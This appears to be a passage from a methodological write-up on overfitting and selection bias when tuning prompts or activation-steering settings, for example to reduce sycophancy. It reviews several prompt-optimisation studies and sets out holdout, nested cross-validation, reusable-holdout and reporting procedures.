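The reflector writes prompts using the training tasks, and the validation tasks only affect which candidates are kept. Little information about the validation tasks can therefore enter a prompt, however long it gets.

### A research agent tuned on 24 tasks

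Lumer and colleagues ran the search three times. In the first run, described earlier, the score on 500 tasks about other topics rose only from 0.702 to 0.781.

| Run | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

All three gains on new tasks are clearly above zero. The shortfall between the two columns varies almost fivefold, so a single search gives a poor estimate of it.

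In the first run, the instructions grew from 1,069 to 3,611 words, and nearly half of the final text was a list of training questions with their answers. This list could hardly have raised the validation score, because the validation tasks shared no topics with the training tasks. Even on the 24 training questions, the new instructions raised the score by only 0.090. The list could add little there because the agent already answered 92% of those questions correctly with the starting instructions, and most of the remaining score depended on the quality of its citations.

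A rough calculation partly supports Lumer and colleagues' preferred explanation, which is selection on a small, noisily scored set. Their results on the 500 tasks imply that the gain on a single task has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the average gain over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. If the six rewritten candidates were equally good, picking the best would inflate the gain by about 0.06, a little over half of the average shortfall of 0.106 over the three runs.

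The rest could be luck in the choice of the 24 validation tasks. Repeating the search on the same tasks doesn't remove that luck. In the first run, 0.030 of the shortfall arose because the starting instructions scored lower on the validation tasks than on the test tasks, which is unrelated to choosing among rewrites.

Lumer and colleagues also tested a version of the prompt without the answer list. It kept general rules, such as attaching one citation to each claim and checking that the cited page supports it. On 100 new tasks, the full prompt gained 0.083 and this version gained 0.047. With so few tasks, neither the 0.047 gain nor the 0.036 difference between the two prompts is distinguishable from zero on its own.

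### Optimised prompts that did worse than the original

Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, tuned instructions for GPT-4o mini on 30 multi-step arithmetic problems and tested them on 50 others. Each figure is an average over five runs:

| Instructions | Accuracy on the 50 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 62.4% |
| After optimisation with a version of GEPA | 34.0% |
| After optimisation with MAGE | 46.4% |
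| Hand-written prompt for maths problems | 70.0% |

MAGE, Singh's own optimiser, adds a memory of earlier searches, rewards shorter instructions and adjusts its scoring as it goes. It did better than GEPA but still finished 16 points below the starting prompt.

Singh attributes the drop to overfitting, arguing that with only 30 examples, a few similar failures dominate the feedback and push the instructions towards a narrow strategy. The scores on the tuning problems don't fit this explanation well. In the one GEPA run for which Singh lists them, accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 40.0%, a gain of two problems. A gap between 40% on the tuning problems and about 34% on new ones is fairly ordinary.

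The starting prompt scored 33.3% on the tuning problems and 62.4% on the test problems. A random split of 80 problems would produce a difference that large only once or twice in a hundred attempts. Perhaps the tuning problems were harder, or the two stages scored answers differently. Singh also notes that some other training accuracies in the same table are impossible with 30 problems.

The experiment shows that a tuned prompt can score far below the one it replaced, but it doesn't establish why. Tuning doesn't always lower the score. On a set of logic puzzles, the same version of GEPA averaged 79.2%, which matched the starting prompt's score.

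### A tie on 24 examples

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, studied a panel of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat that decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The copies play a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, each with its own instructions. An optimiser modelled on GEPA produced seven alternative versions of these instructions, two of which tied on the 24 development examples:

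| Instructions | Correct on 24 development examples | Correct on 120 held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 (62.5%) | 64 (53.3%) |
| New skeptic | 16 (66.7%) | 71 (59.2%) |
| New domain expert | 16 (66.7%) | 61 (50.8%) |

The tie meant very little, because the standard error of a score on 24 examples is about 10 points. On the held-out examples, the new skeptic beat the version it had tied with by ten examples, or 8.34 points, and solved every example that any other version solved. If two versions were equally good, a ten-to-nil split on the examples that only one of them solved would occur about once in 500 comparisons. However, these were the best and worst of eight versions, which form 28 pairs, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

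The new skeptic's advantage over the original instructions is also uncertain. It fixed seven examples and broke none, which gives a p-value of 0.016, or 0.11 after correcting for the seven alternatives tested. Rerunning the original instructions changed their score by about 3.3 points. However, the new skeptic also gained 5 points on another 120 examples ($p = 0.031$). All seven of its fixes were on examples where the panel had previously declined to give a verdict, so the rewrite mainly shifted the threshold for giving one, much as a change in steering strength might.

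Ji describes the result as severe overfitting to the development set, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The new domain expert beat the original by one example on the development set and lost to it by three on the held-out set, which is within the variation between reruns. The original instructions scored 9.2 points lower on the held-out examples than on the development examples, although this search hadn't tuned them. The new skeptic's score fell by only 7.5 points. A lower score on new examples doesn't by itself show overfitting, because those examples may just be harder, so the drop has to be compared with the unmodified version's drop.

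### Clinical notes with almost no gap

In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) used three differently worded prompts to extract the same 17 facts from hospital discharge summaries. On 150 tuning notes, one prompt often disagreed with the other two. A larger model read samples of these disagreements and rewrote that prompt, and a program rejected any rewrite that changed the output format. Two rounds of this reduced the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75.

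Murin then froze the prompts and tested them once on 150 holdout notes. Cohen's kappa measured how much two prompts agreed beyond chance, with 1 being perfect agreement. The median kappa was 0.70 on both the tuning and holdout notes, and slightly lower on larger samples (0.66 on 1,000 notes and 0.65 on 5,000).

This suggests that the prompts are stable, but kappa measures agreement, not accuracy, so three prompts that make the same mistakes would score perfectly. The median also covers all pairs of prompts and nearly all 17 facts, while the loop changed one prompt to fix particular disagreements. The median could therefore have stayed near 0.70 even if those fixes had failed on new notes. Counting the targeted disagreements on the holdout notes would test the fixes more directly.

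### Which differences could explain the outcomes

| Study | Examples used for choosing | Scoring | Versions compared | Winning text | Result on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumer and colleagues | 24 | graded largely by judge models | 7 | 3,611 words | 39% of the gain remained |
| Singh | 30 | right or wrong | 3 in each of 3 rounds | probably tens of words | 28 points below the start |
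| Ji | 24 | right or wrong, with variation between reruns | 8 | one rewritten role | 6 points above or 3 below the start |
| Murin | 150 | agreement on 17 facts per note | 2 rounds of rewrites | a long questionnaire | almost no change in agreement |

Set size could explain much of the contrast. The standard error for the same kind of score is 2.5 times as large on 24 examples as on 150. Scoring noise and the number of versions compared could both have contributed to the shortfall in the research agent's gain. They explain less of Singh's result, because the optimised prompt's tuning score was not especially high.

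Length is the least convincing explanation. Singh's prompts were probably among the shortest and had the worst result. The MAGE optimiser's recorded comments mention prompts of 39 to 43 words. In Lumer and colleagues' study, two candidates of more than 4,000 words scored 0.034 and 0.069 below the winner on the validation tasks. Differences of that size are about what chance would produce on 24 tasks, though Lumer and colleagues treat them as a sign that the extra text did harm.

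Comparing the four studies can't separate the effects of these factors. The clinical project had the largest tuning set, many marks per example and few rewrites, and it measured something different from the others. Any of these could account for its small gap. Separating them would take an experiment that changes one factor at a time and repeats each search several times.

The 17 runs by Mitra and Mahmud that ended with a changed prompt give a better idea of the typical shortfall. They used validation sets of 14 to 32 examples and at most three rewrites per run. The average gain was 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 on test examples, about a third less. Nearly all of the shortfall came from the seven runs with larger gains, which averaged 15.0 points on validation and 8.9 on test. The other ten runs, on multiple-choice exams, averaged 2.9 and 2.6. Because the optimiser also reads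 the validation examples, the shortfall could come from selection or from prompt text written to suit those examples.

### Why fluent prompts cost fewer bits

A long prompt doesn't necessarily take many bits to describe, because much of the text may be predictable. PAC-Bayes bounds use this fact. Like the description-length bounds for small updates, they rely on shares set in advance, one for each possible prompt, which together form the prior. For a single chosen prompt $p$, the cost in bits is

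$$-\log_2 P(p) = -\sum_i \log_2 P(t_i \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

where $t_1, t_2, \dots$ are its tokens and $c$ is a context fixed in advance. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, take these probabilities from a language model. If the model gives "speech" a 50% chance after "Is this hate", that token costs one bit. A token picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would cost about 17.

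The test task was classifying online comments as hate speech or not. In the table, the context is either empty or a short statement that a prompt for hate speech detection follows. The last column gives the upper limit the union bound would guarantee on the gap for 100 examples at 95% confidence, using these probabilities as the shares.

| Prompt | Context | Cost (bits) | Limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
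| "Is this hate speech?" | task statement | 25 | 32 |
| "Does this input contain hate speech?" | task statement | 39 | 39 |
| "Does this input contain hate speech?" | empty | 57 | 47 |
| A long question that defines hate speech in detail | task statement | 120 | 66 |

The shortest question takes only slightly more bits to encode than a point on the team's grid (21.6 bits, with a limit of 31 points). The task statement shortens the encoding of the handwritten question by 18 bits because it makes that kind of question easier to predict. A prior can also be learnt from data, and Madras and colleagues tried one based on prompts from an earlier search. The guarantee holds only if the examples used to learn such a prior are separate from those used to measure the error.

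At this scale, the bounds are still loose. The best one that Madras and colleagues report is an error of at most 46.8%, with 90% confidence, for a prompt whose measured test error was 11.2%, while a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. The 46.8% figure is also doubtful, since their printed formula gives about 61% with the stated 160 examples, and the simpler union bound gives 38%. They note that earlier work by Akinwande and colleagues obtained much tighter bounds, but with around 10,000 examples.

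A preference for predictable prompts might still improve the search itself. Optimising for accuracy alone produced the long question, with an error of 8.7% in tuning and 14.1% on test examples. Optimising the bound produced the four-word question, with errors of 13.1% and 11.2%. One would expect this if the preference reduced overfitting, but the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap.

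### Related tasks

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TextReg* that a different failure can occur, in which a tuned prompt still works on new examples of the task it was tuned for but does badly on harder or slightly different tasks. The likely cause is rules in the prompt that fit only a few cases. In a counting task, for instance, a rule to list every item before counting always applies, while a rule about whether tomatoes are vegetables rarely matters.

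The paper's method, TextReg, is meant to keep such rules out. It discards feedback that concerns only particular examples, then checks whether each rewrite has made the prompt longer or narrower. If so, it requests a shorter or more general version next time.

Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and on grade-school maths problems. They then tested them on puzzles with five and seven objects and on two other maths collections, using four models. The baseline was a fixed prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. TextGrad, an existing optimiser, scored below this fixed prompt in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and task, above it in seven and level with it in three. The differences were large in both directions:

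| Model and task | Fixed prompt | TextGrad | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini, logical deduction with 5 objects | 57.0% | 46.1% | 57.9% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, maths problems (MultiArith) | 97.0% | 86.8% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tracking 7 shuffled objects | 48.5% | 66.7% | 76.6% |

TextReg beat TextGrad in 23 of the 24 combinations, which is good evidence that controlling narrow rules helps. TextGrad's failures are harder to interpret, because the optimiser tuned its prompts on Qwen2.5 7B and the researchers tested them on four other models, so the model changed along with the task. The results also include no scores on the original tasks, so they don't show whether the prompts still worked there.

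### What carries over to steering

A search over five numbers can't produce anything like an answer list. The nearest equivalent is the steering vector, which could reflect quirks of the questions used to derive it. Prompt optimisers also depend on written feedback, while a search over strengths and layers needs only scores. When Lumer and colleagues gave the reflector only an overall score, the average gain on new tasks fell from 0.075 to −0.021 over two runs.

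Selection bias affects text prompts and model modifications in the same way, because it doesn't depend on whether a candidate consists of words or numbers. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, picking the best of six on 24 examples inflates the score by about 0.26 standard deviations of a single mark, and picking the best of 200 on 100 prompts inflates it by about 0.28. The team's larger tuning set therefore roughly offsets the extra bias from its much larger number of trials.

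The team's candidates are probably more alike, which would reduce the inflation further. Outside the multiple-choice exams, Mitra and Mahmud's rewritten prompts changed the marks on 23% to 35% of the test examples. Switching between two neighbouring steering strengths should change the marks on far fewer examples.

Tuning a steering configuration also risks worse performance on related tasks, even though its five numbers can't contain a rule about tomatoes. A vector that only makes "No" more likely, as in the earlier example, works like a narrow rule. TextReg can check a prompt's text for such rules, but a steering configuration has no comparable text to check.

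## Test procedures that support a claim about new prompts

Inspecting five steering numbers does not show whether they fit quirks of the tuning prompts, so the evidence has to come from prompts that the search never used. The most convincing evidence comes from choosing one configuration and testing it once on those prompts. Other procedures help when there are too few prompts for this, or when the team wants to reuse the test prompts.

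### One final test of one configuration

The team freezes the winning configuration, draws new prompts from the pool, and scores the modified and unmodified models on them once. Before seeing the scores, it writes down the scorer, the number of prompts and the result it will report.

The benefit is clearest when failures are rarer than the team's 40%. In the earlier case where all 200 configurations truly fail on 10% of prompts, the configuration with the best tuning score typically fails on about 3 of the 100 tuning prompts. Suppose it then fails on 40 of 400 new prompts. The Wilson interval for its failure rate is 7.4% to 13.3%, with no correction needed for the 200 trials because the new prompts played no part in choosing the configuration. Subtracting the tuning failure rate of 3% gives an interval of 4.4 to 10.3 points for the generalisation gap.

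This works however the search found the configuration, and it takes little compute. Testing both models on 400 prompts requires 800 answers, compared with 20,000 for the search. If someone has to write the prompts, that is most of the work.

The test can still go wrong in ways that the interval doesn't reflect. If the same mistaken belief appears in both the tuning and test prompts, the test prompts aren't really new. If steering made the model avoid the phrases that a keyword rule matches, the rule will miss the same kinds of answers on the test prompts. A team that later repeats the search on all 500 prompts and deploys the new winner is deploying an untested modification.

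### What a second look costs

Suppose the team is disappointed by the 10% and repeats the search with new random seeds, testing each winner on the same 400 prompts, until it has tested ten winners in total. If all ten have a true rate of 10% and their errors are independent, the best measured rate will be about 7.8% on average. The team has started to tune on its test set, although the bias is still modest because 400 prompts give fairly precise scores.

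If the team chooses only from the grid of 3.2 million configurations, a 400-prompt test guarantees an error of at most 15 points however often the team reuses it, compared with 7 points for a single use. The guarantee no longer holds if the team reads the 40 failures and derives a new steering vector to fix them, because the vector's 4,096 numbers then depend on the test prompts.

Reusing a holdout set can mislead even when the analyst uses it only to check individual variables. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 variables. The labels were random, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations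 in training. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set.

If the team expects to need several attempts, it can check only whether each attempt's winning configuration meets a preset target, and stop at the first pass. It reaches a fifth attempt only if the first four failed, so it can't use the earlier test results to favour a particular configuration. Dividing the tolerated error probability by the planned number of attempts is then enough to correct for repeated testing. This holds only if the team doesn't see the scores or individual answers along the way.

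### Nested cross-validation with only 100 prompts

If only 100 prompts exist, the team can make each of them a test prompt in turn. Nested cross-validation works like this:

1. Divide the prompts into five groups of 20, keeping prompts on the same topic together.
2. Set one group aside and run the complete search on the other 80 prompts.
3. Score that search's winner on the 20 prompts set aside.
4. Repeat for the other four groups and average the 100 marks.
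5. Run the search once more on all 100 prompts to get the configuration to deploy.

Every step that uses the prompts belongs in step 2. If the steering vector comes from these prompts, the team must derive it again from each set of 80. The team must also repeat any choice between ways of deriving it, any setting of a threshold and any removal of prompts that look odd. The team in the running example derived its vector from a separate collection, so it can use the same vector for every set, provided the collection doesn't overlap with the 100 prompts.

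Deriving the vector outside the loop would probably do more harm than tuning the strength there. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* compares similar mistakes in ordinary classifiers. Selecting input variables on all the data biased the results considerably, while tuning parameters on all the data biased them much less. Fully nested cross-validation was unbiased at every sample size tested. Deriving a vector resembles selecting variables because both use the data to set or choose among thousands of numbers.

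For an adaptive search, the procedure takes about 100,000 answers, five times as many as the original search. If the team listed its 200 configurations in advance and the vector is fixed, the procedure takes almost no extra computation because the team can reuse the existing table of marks. For each group of 20 prompts, the team picks the configuration with the best score on the other 80 and looks up its marks on the 20. This shortcut doesn't work for an adaptive search, because all 100 prompts influenced which configurations are in the table.

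The average describes the search procedure when it is run on 80 prompts, not the final configuration. The documentation of a medical prediction tool, *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes*, makes the same distinction between its nested results and the final model it saves. The average is a reasonable guide to the final configuration if the five searches choose similar layers and strengths, but if their choices differ widely, it may describe none of them well.

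The uncertainty is also hard to calculate. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove for ordinary linear regression that cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets, not the error of the model at hand. They also show that the usual intervals can be much too narrow, because each observation serves for both training and testing. In the team's case, any two of the five searches share 60 of their 80 prompts. Bates and colleagues propose a correction that gave approximately correct intervals in many of their examples. They call it nested cross-validation too, although its purpose is to estimate the variance. It requires many complete rounds of cross-validation, and *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) tries to reduce that computation for one family of models.

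### Tuning examples that nobody counted

Published claims can look stronger than they should when researchers don't count all their tuning data. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) examined claims that a language model could learn a task from a handful of examples. The researchers making these claims had often used many more examples to choose the wording of the prompt.

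Perez and colleagues chose prompt wordings using only a handful of examples. They tested nine models on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born, with about 12 wordings for each kind. To compare wordings, they put four of five examples in the prompt, tested the model on the fifth, and repeated this until each example had served as the test. The chosen wordings scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones. For most models, the chosen wordings beat the average wording only about 56% of the time, and using up to 40 examples brought no consistent improvement.

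The 5-to-7-point difference may be somewhat too large. Perez and colleagues seem to have chosen the best wording using the same test scores they report for it, which come from about 120 examples per kind of question. If 12 wordings all had a true accuracy of 40% and independent errors, the highest-scoring one would score about 7 points above its true accuracy. Real wordings differ in accuracy and share much of their random error, so the inflation must be smaller, but it isn't zero.

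Another experiment resembles tuning a few intervention parameters. ADAPET, a method for fine-tuning a model on 32 examples, has two settings that its developers had chosen using extra validation data. Perez and colleagues tried 16 combinations of these settings. The best combinations averaged 77.2 over eight language tasks, those selected by cross-validation averaged 73.0, and a random choice would have averaged 73.9. Without the extra data, ADAPET scored lower than two older methods that it had appeared to beat.

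Settings borrowed from earlier work may also have been tuned on the test prompts. If the team takes layer 13 from a paper that chose it using the same sycophancy questions, those questions have already influenced the team's configuration. Perez and colleagues therefore advise against reusing settings that were tuned on the same benchmark.

### Choosing the winner more cautiously

A team can also make its search less likely to pick a lucky configuration by averaging each score with those of nearby settings. Suppose strengths of 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2 produce 9, 3 and 11 failures in 100. The 3 could be real or lucky, and averaging it with its neighbours gives about 8. The statistical model in a Bayesian search refines this by estimating from the scores how much weight to give nearby settings. Smoothing can't remove luck that neighbouring settings share, and it may lead the team to reject a good configuration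 if the behaviour responds in narrow peaks, as Robertson and colleagues found for some behaviours.

Schneider and colleagues describe a method that Andrew Ng published in 1997. It skips the top-scoring configurations and picks one slightly further down the list, at a position that depends on how noisy the scores are. It helped on noisy synthetic data but was too cautious when there was little noise. It also assumes that configurations are drawn independently, so it can't be used with adaptive search.

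A simpler option is to re-score the ten leading configurations on 100 fresh prompts, which takes 1,000 answers. Each new score is unbiased, but picking the best of the ten reintroduces selection bias. If all ten truly fail on 10% of prompts and their errors are independent, the best will show about 5.7 failures on average rather than 10. This extra round makes sense for a team with thousands of spare prompts, but a team with few may get more use from them in the search itself, as Lévesque's results on reserved data suggest.

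Stopping early is less promising because it reduced overtuning in the tuning runs on tabular data but did not reliably improve the final result. Even with these methods, the winning score is not a fair measurement, so the team still needs the final test.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues wanted to let an analyst consult the same holdout set many times. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, uses one open set of prompts, which the analyst can examine freely, and one hidden set. For each configuration the analyst asks about, a program does the following:

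1. It computes the configuration's average score on both sets.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the score on the open set.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the score on the hidden set with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

As long as the configurations don't overfit the open set, the analyst learns almost nothing about the hidden one. The noise limits what the analyst can learn from the remaining answers, because replacing any single hidden prompt would hardly change the probabilities of the possible answers. This property is called differential privacy, which researchers first developed to protect personal data. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result.

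For 200 questions, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.5 million hidden prompts, far more than the team has. Drawing 450 new prompts for each question would give the same tolerance with 90,000 prompts in total.

Dwork and colleagues say they didn't intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment used much less noise than the proof needs. But the experiment also had 10,000 hidden examples, which gives a standard error of half a point, and its threshold was 4 points, or eight standard errors. With 100 hidden prompts, eight standard errors would be 40 points, so the program would report almost any open score as confirmed.

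The team has a better option than Thresholdout, which is meant for analysts whose possible choices nobody can list in advance. Because the team can count its configurations, it can use one limit for the whole grid. With 1,000 hidden prompts, that limit is 10 points, however often the team looks at the results.

### The Ladder

Machine-learning competitions face the same problem, since entrants can use their public scores to improve their next entry. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that shows a new score only if the entry's error rate is lower than the entrant's previous best by more than a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the old score. New scores are rounded to a multiple of the step.

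Without such a rule, an entrant can score well above chance with no knowledge of the task, using an attack that Blum and Hardt describe. The entrant submits random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. By a rough calculation, 200 random lists are enough to reach about 78% on 100 hidden labels. A steering search can't combine configurations by majority vote, so this result is a worst case rather than a forecast for such a search.

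In Blum and Hardt's simulations with 4,000 hidden labels, the Ladder kept the attack's advantage small. They also applied it to 1,785 entries from a real photo-quality competition, where it barely changed the ranking. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the result mainly suggests that the Ladder does little harm.

The Ladder's guarantee is too weak to be useful on 100 prompts. With 200 trials and 95% confidence, the best choice of step gives a limit of about 76 points. With 1,000 prompts the limit is still about 34 points, compared with 10 from counting the grid. Restarting the search with a fresh Ladder weakens the guarantee further, because it is much like opening a new account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls.

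The Ladder may be more useful to the team as a cautious rule for choosing configurations. One version, which has no fixed step, accepts a new leader only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. In the running example, the leader from trial 90 had 43 sycophantic answers and the one from trial 164 had 40. Suppose the later configuration corrected seven sycophantic answers but introduced four new ones. The standard error is then 3.3 points, so the rule rejects the 3-point improvement and keeps the earlier configuration, which has the lower true rate of sycophancy (45% against 47%). If only seven answers had changed, five for the better and two for the worse, the standard error would have been 2.6 points and the rule would have accepted the worse configuration.

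### Tests on other kinds of prompt

A final test on the pool says nothing certain about prompts from elsewhere. The team needs a separate test for each kind of change it cares about, with the unmodified model as a comparison each time:

| Test | How to run it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | rewrite test prompts without changing the belief | a configuration that depends on phrases such as "That's right, isn't it?" |
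| Another source | use prompts by someone who hasn't seen the pool | dependence on one author's style or choice of beliefs |
| New topics | keep whole topics out of deriving and tuning | success limited to familiar subjects |
| Separate scorer | have people or an unrelated judge model grade the answers | a change in wording that fooled the original scorer |

The team should also include users who are right, to catch a configuration that merely favours "No".

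The results of each test need to be reported separately, because a combined average could hide a failure on reworded prompts behind a large improvement on the pool. A hundred prompts per test are enough to detect a collapse but not a small decline, since the standard error of the improvement is about 5 points if steering changes a quarter of the marks.

Lumer and colleagues show how to test on new topics. They grouped tasks by source article and assigned each whole group to training, validation or testing. To check whether this separation mattered, they also tested the optimised instructions on 96 new questions about the training topics. The gain was 0.112 on those questions and 0.079 on unfamiliar topics, a difference that could easily be chance.

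To check their judge models, one of the researchers also labelled 48 citations without seeing the judges' decisions. The judge of factual support agreed with the researcher on 36 of the 45 citations where the two could be compared, and seven of its nine errors were too lenient. A check of this size can expose a very poor judge, but the team would need many more labels to tell whether steering had changed the judge's error rates by a few percentage points.

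### What to disclose, and a split of 500 prompts

Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers report every setting they considered and how they chose, count all validation examples as data used, and state how often they ran the final test. For a tuned model modification, a useful report would include:

- the source, number and topics of the prompts used for deriving, tuning and testing
- every configuration scored, including pilots and abandoned searches, and the rule for choosing the winner
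- the winner's tuning score next to its final score, with the unmodified model's score on both sets
- the number of test prompts that improved and the number that got worse
- how many times anyone looked at results on the test prompts, and what they saw
- the scorer's error rates on answers from both models
- drift on unrelated prompts that the search did not use

Suppose the team has 500 prompts on 500 different topics, 400 from its pool and 100 by another author, and has already derived its vector from other material. It could divide them like this:

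| Prompts | Use | Answers to score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from the pool | tuning, 200 trials | 20,000 |
| 100 from the pool | re-scoring the five leading configurations | 500 |
| 200 from the pool | final test of the winner and the unmodified model | 400 |
| 100 by another author | the same test on a different source | 200 |

The re-scoring round is the easiest to give up. Without it, the final test could use 300 prompts.

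Suppose that on the 200 final prompts the unmodified model gives 120 sycophantic answers (60%) and the modified one gives 94 (47%). The modification removed sycophancy on 38 prompts and introduced it on 12. The 95% interval for the modified model's rate is 40% to 54%, and the interval for the improvement is 6 to 20 points. The team can claim that the modification reduces sycophancy on prompts like those in its pool, although by less than the 20 points it saw in tuning.

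On the other author's prompts, the number of sycophantic answers falls only from 70 to 66, because the modification fixes 12 answers but makes 8 others sycophantic. The interval for that improvement runs from a 5-point deterioration to a 13-point gain, so the team can't claim that the modification works on these prompts. The team also can't claim that the modification works less well on them, because the improvements on the two sets of prompts differ by 9 points with a standard error of about 5.6.
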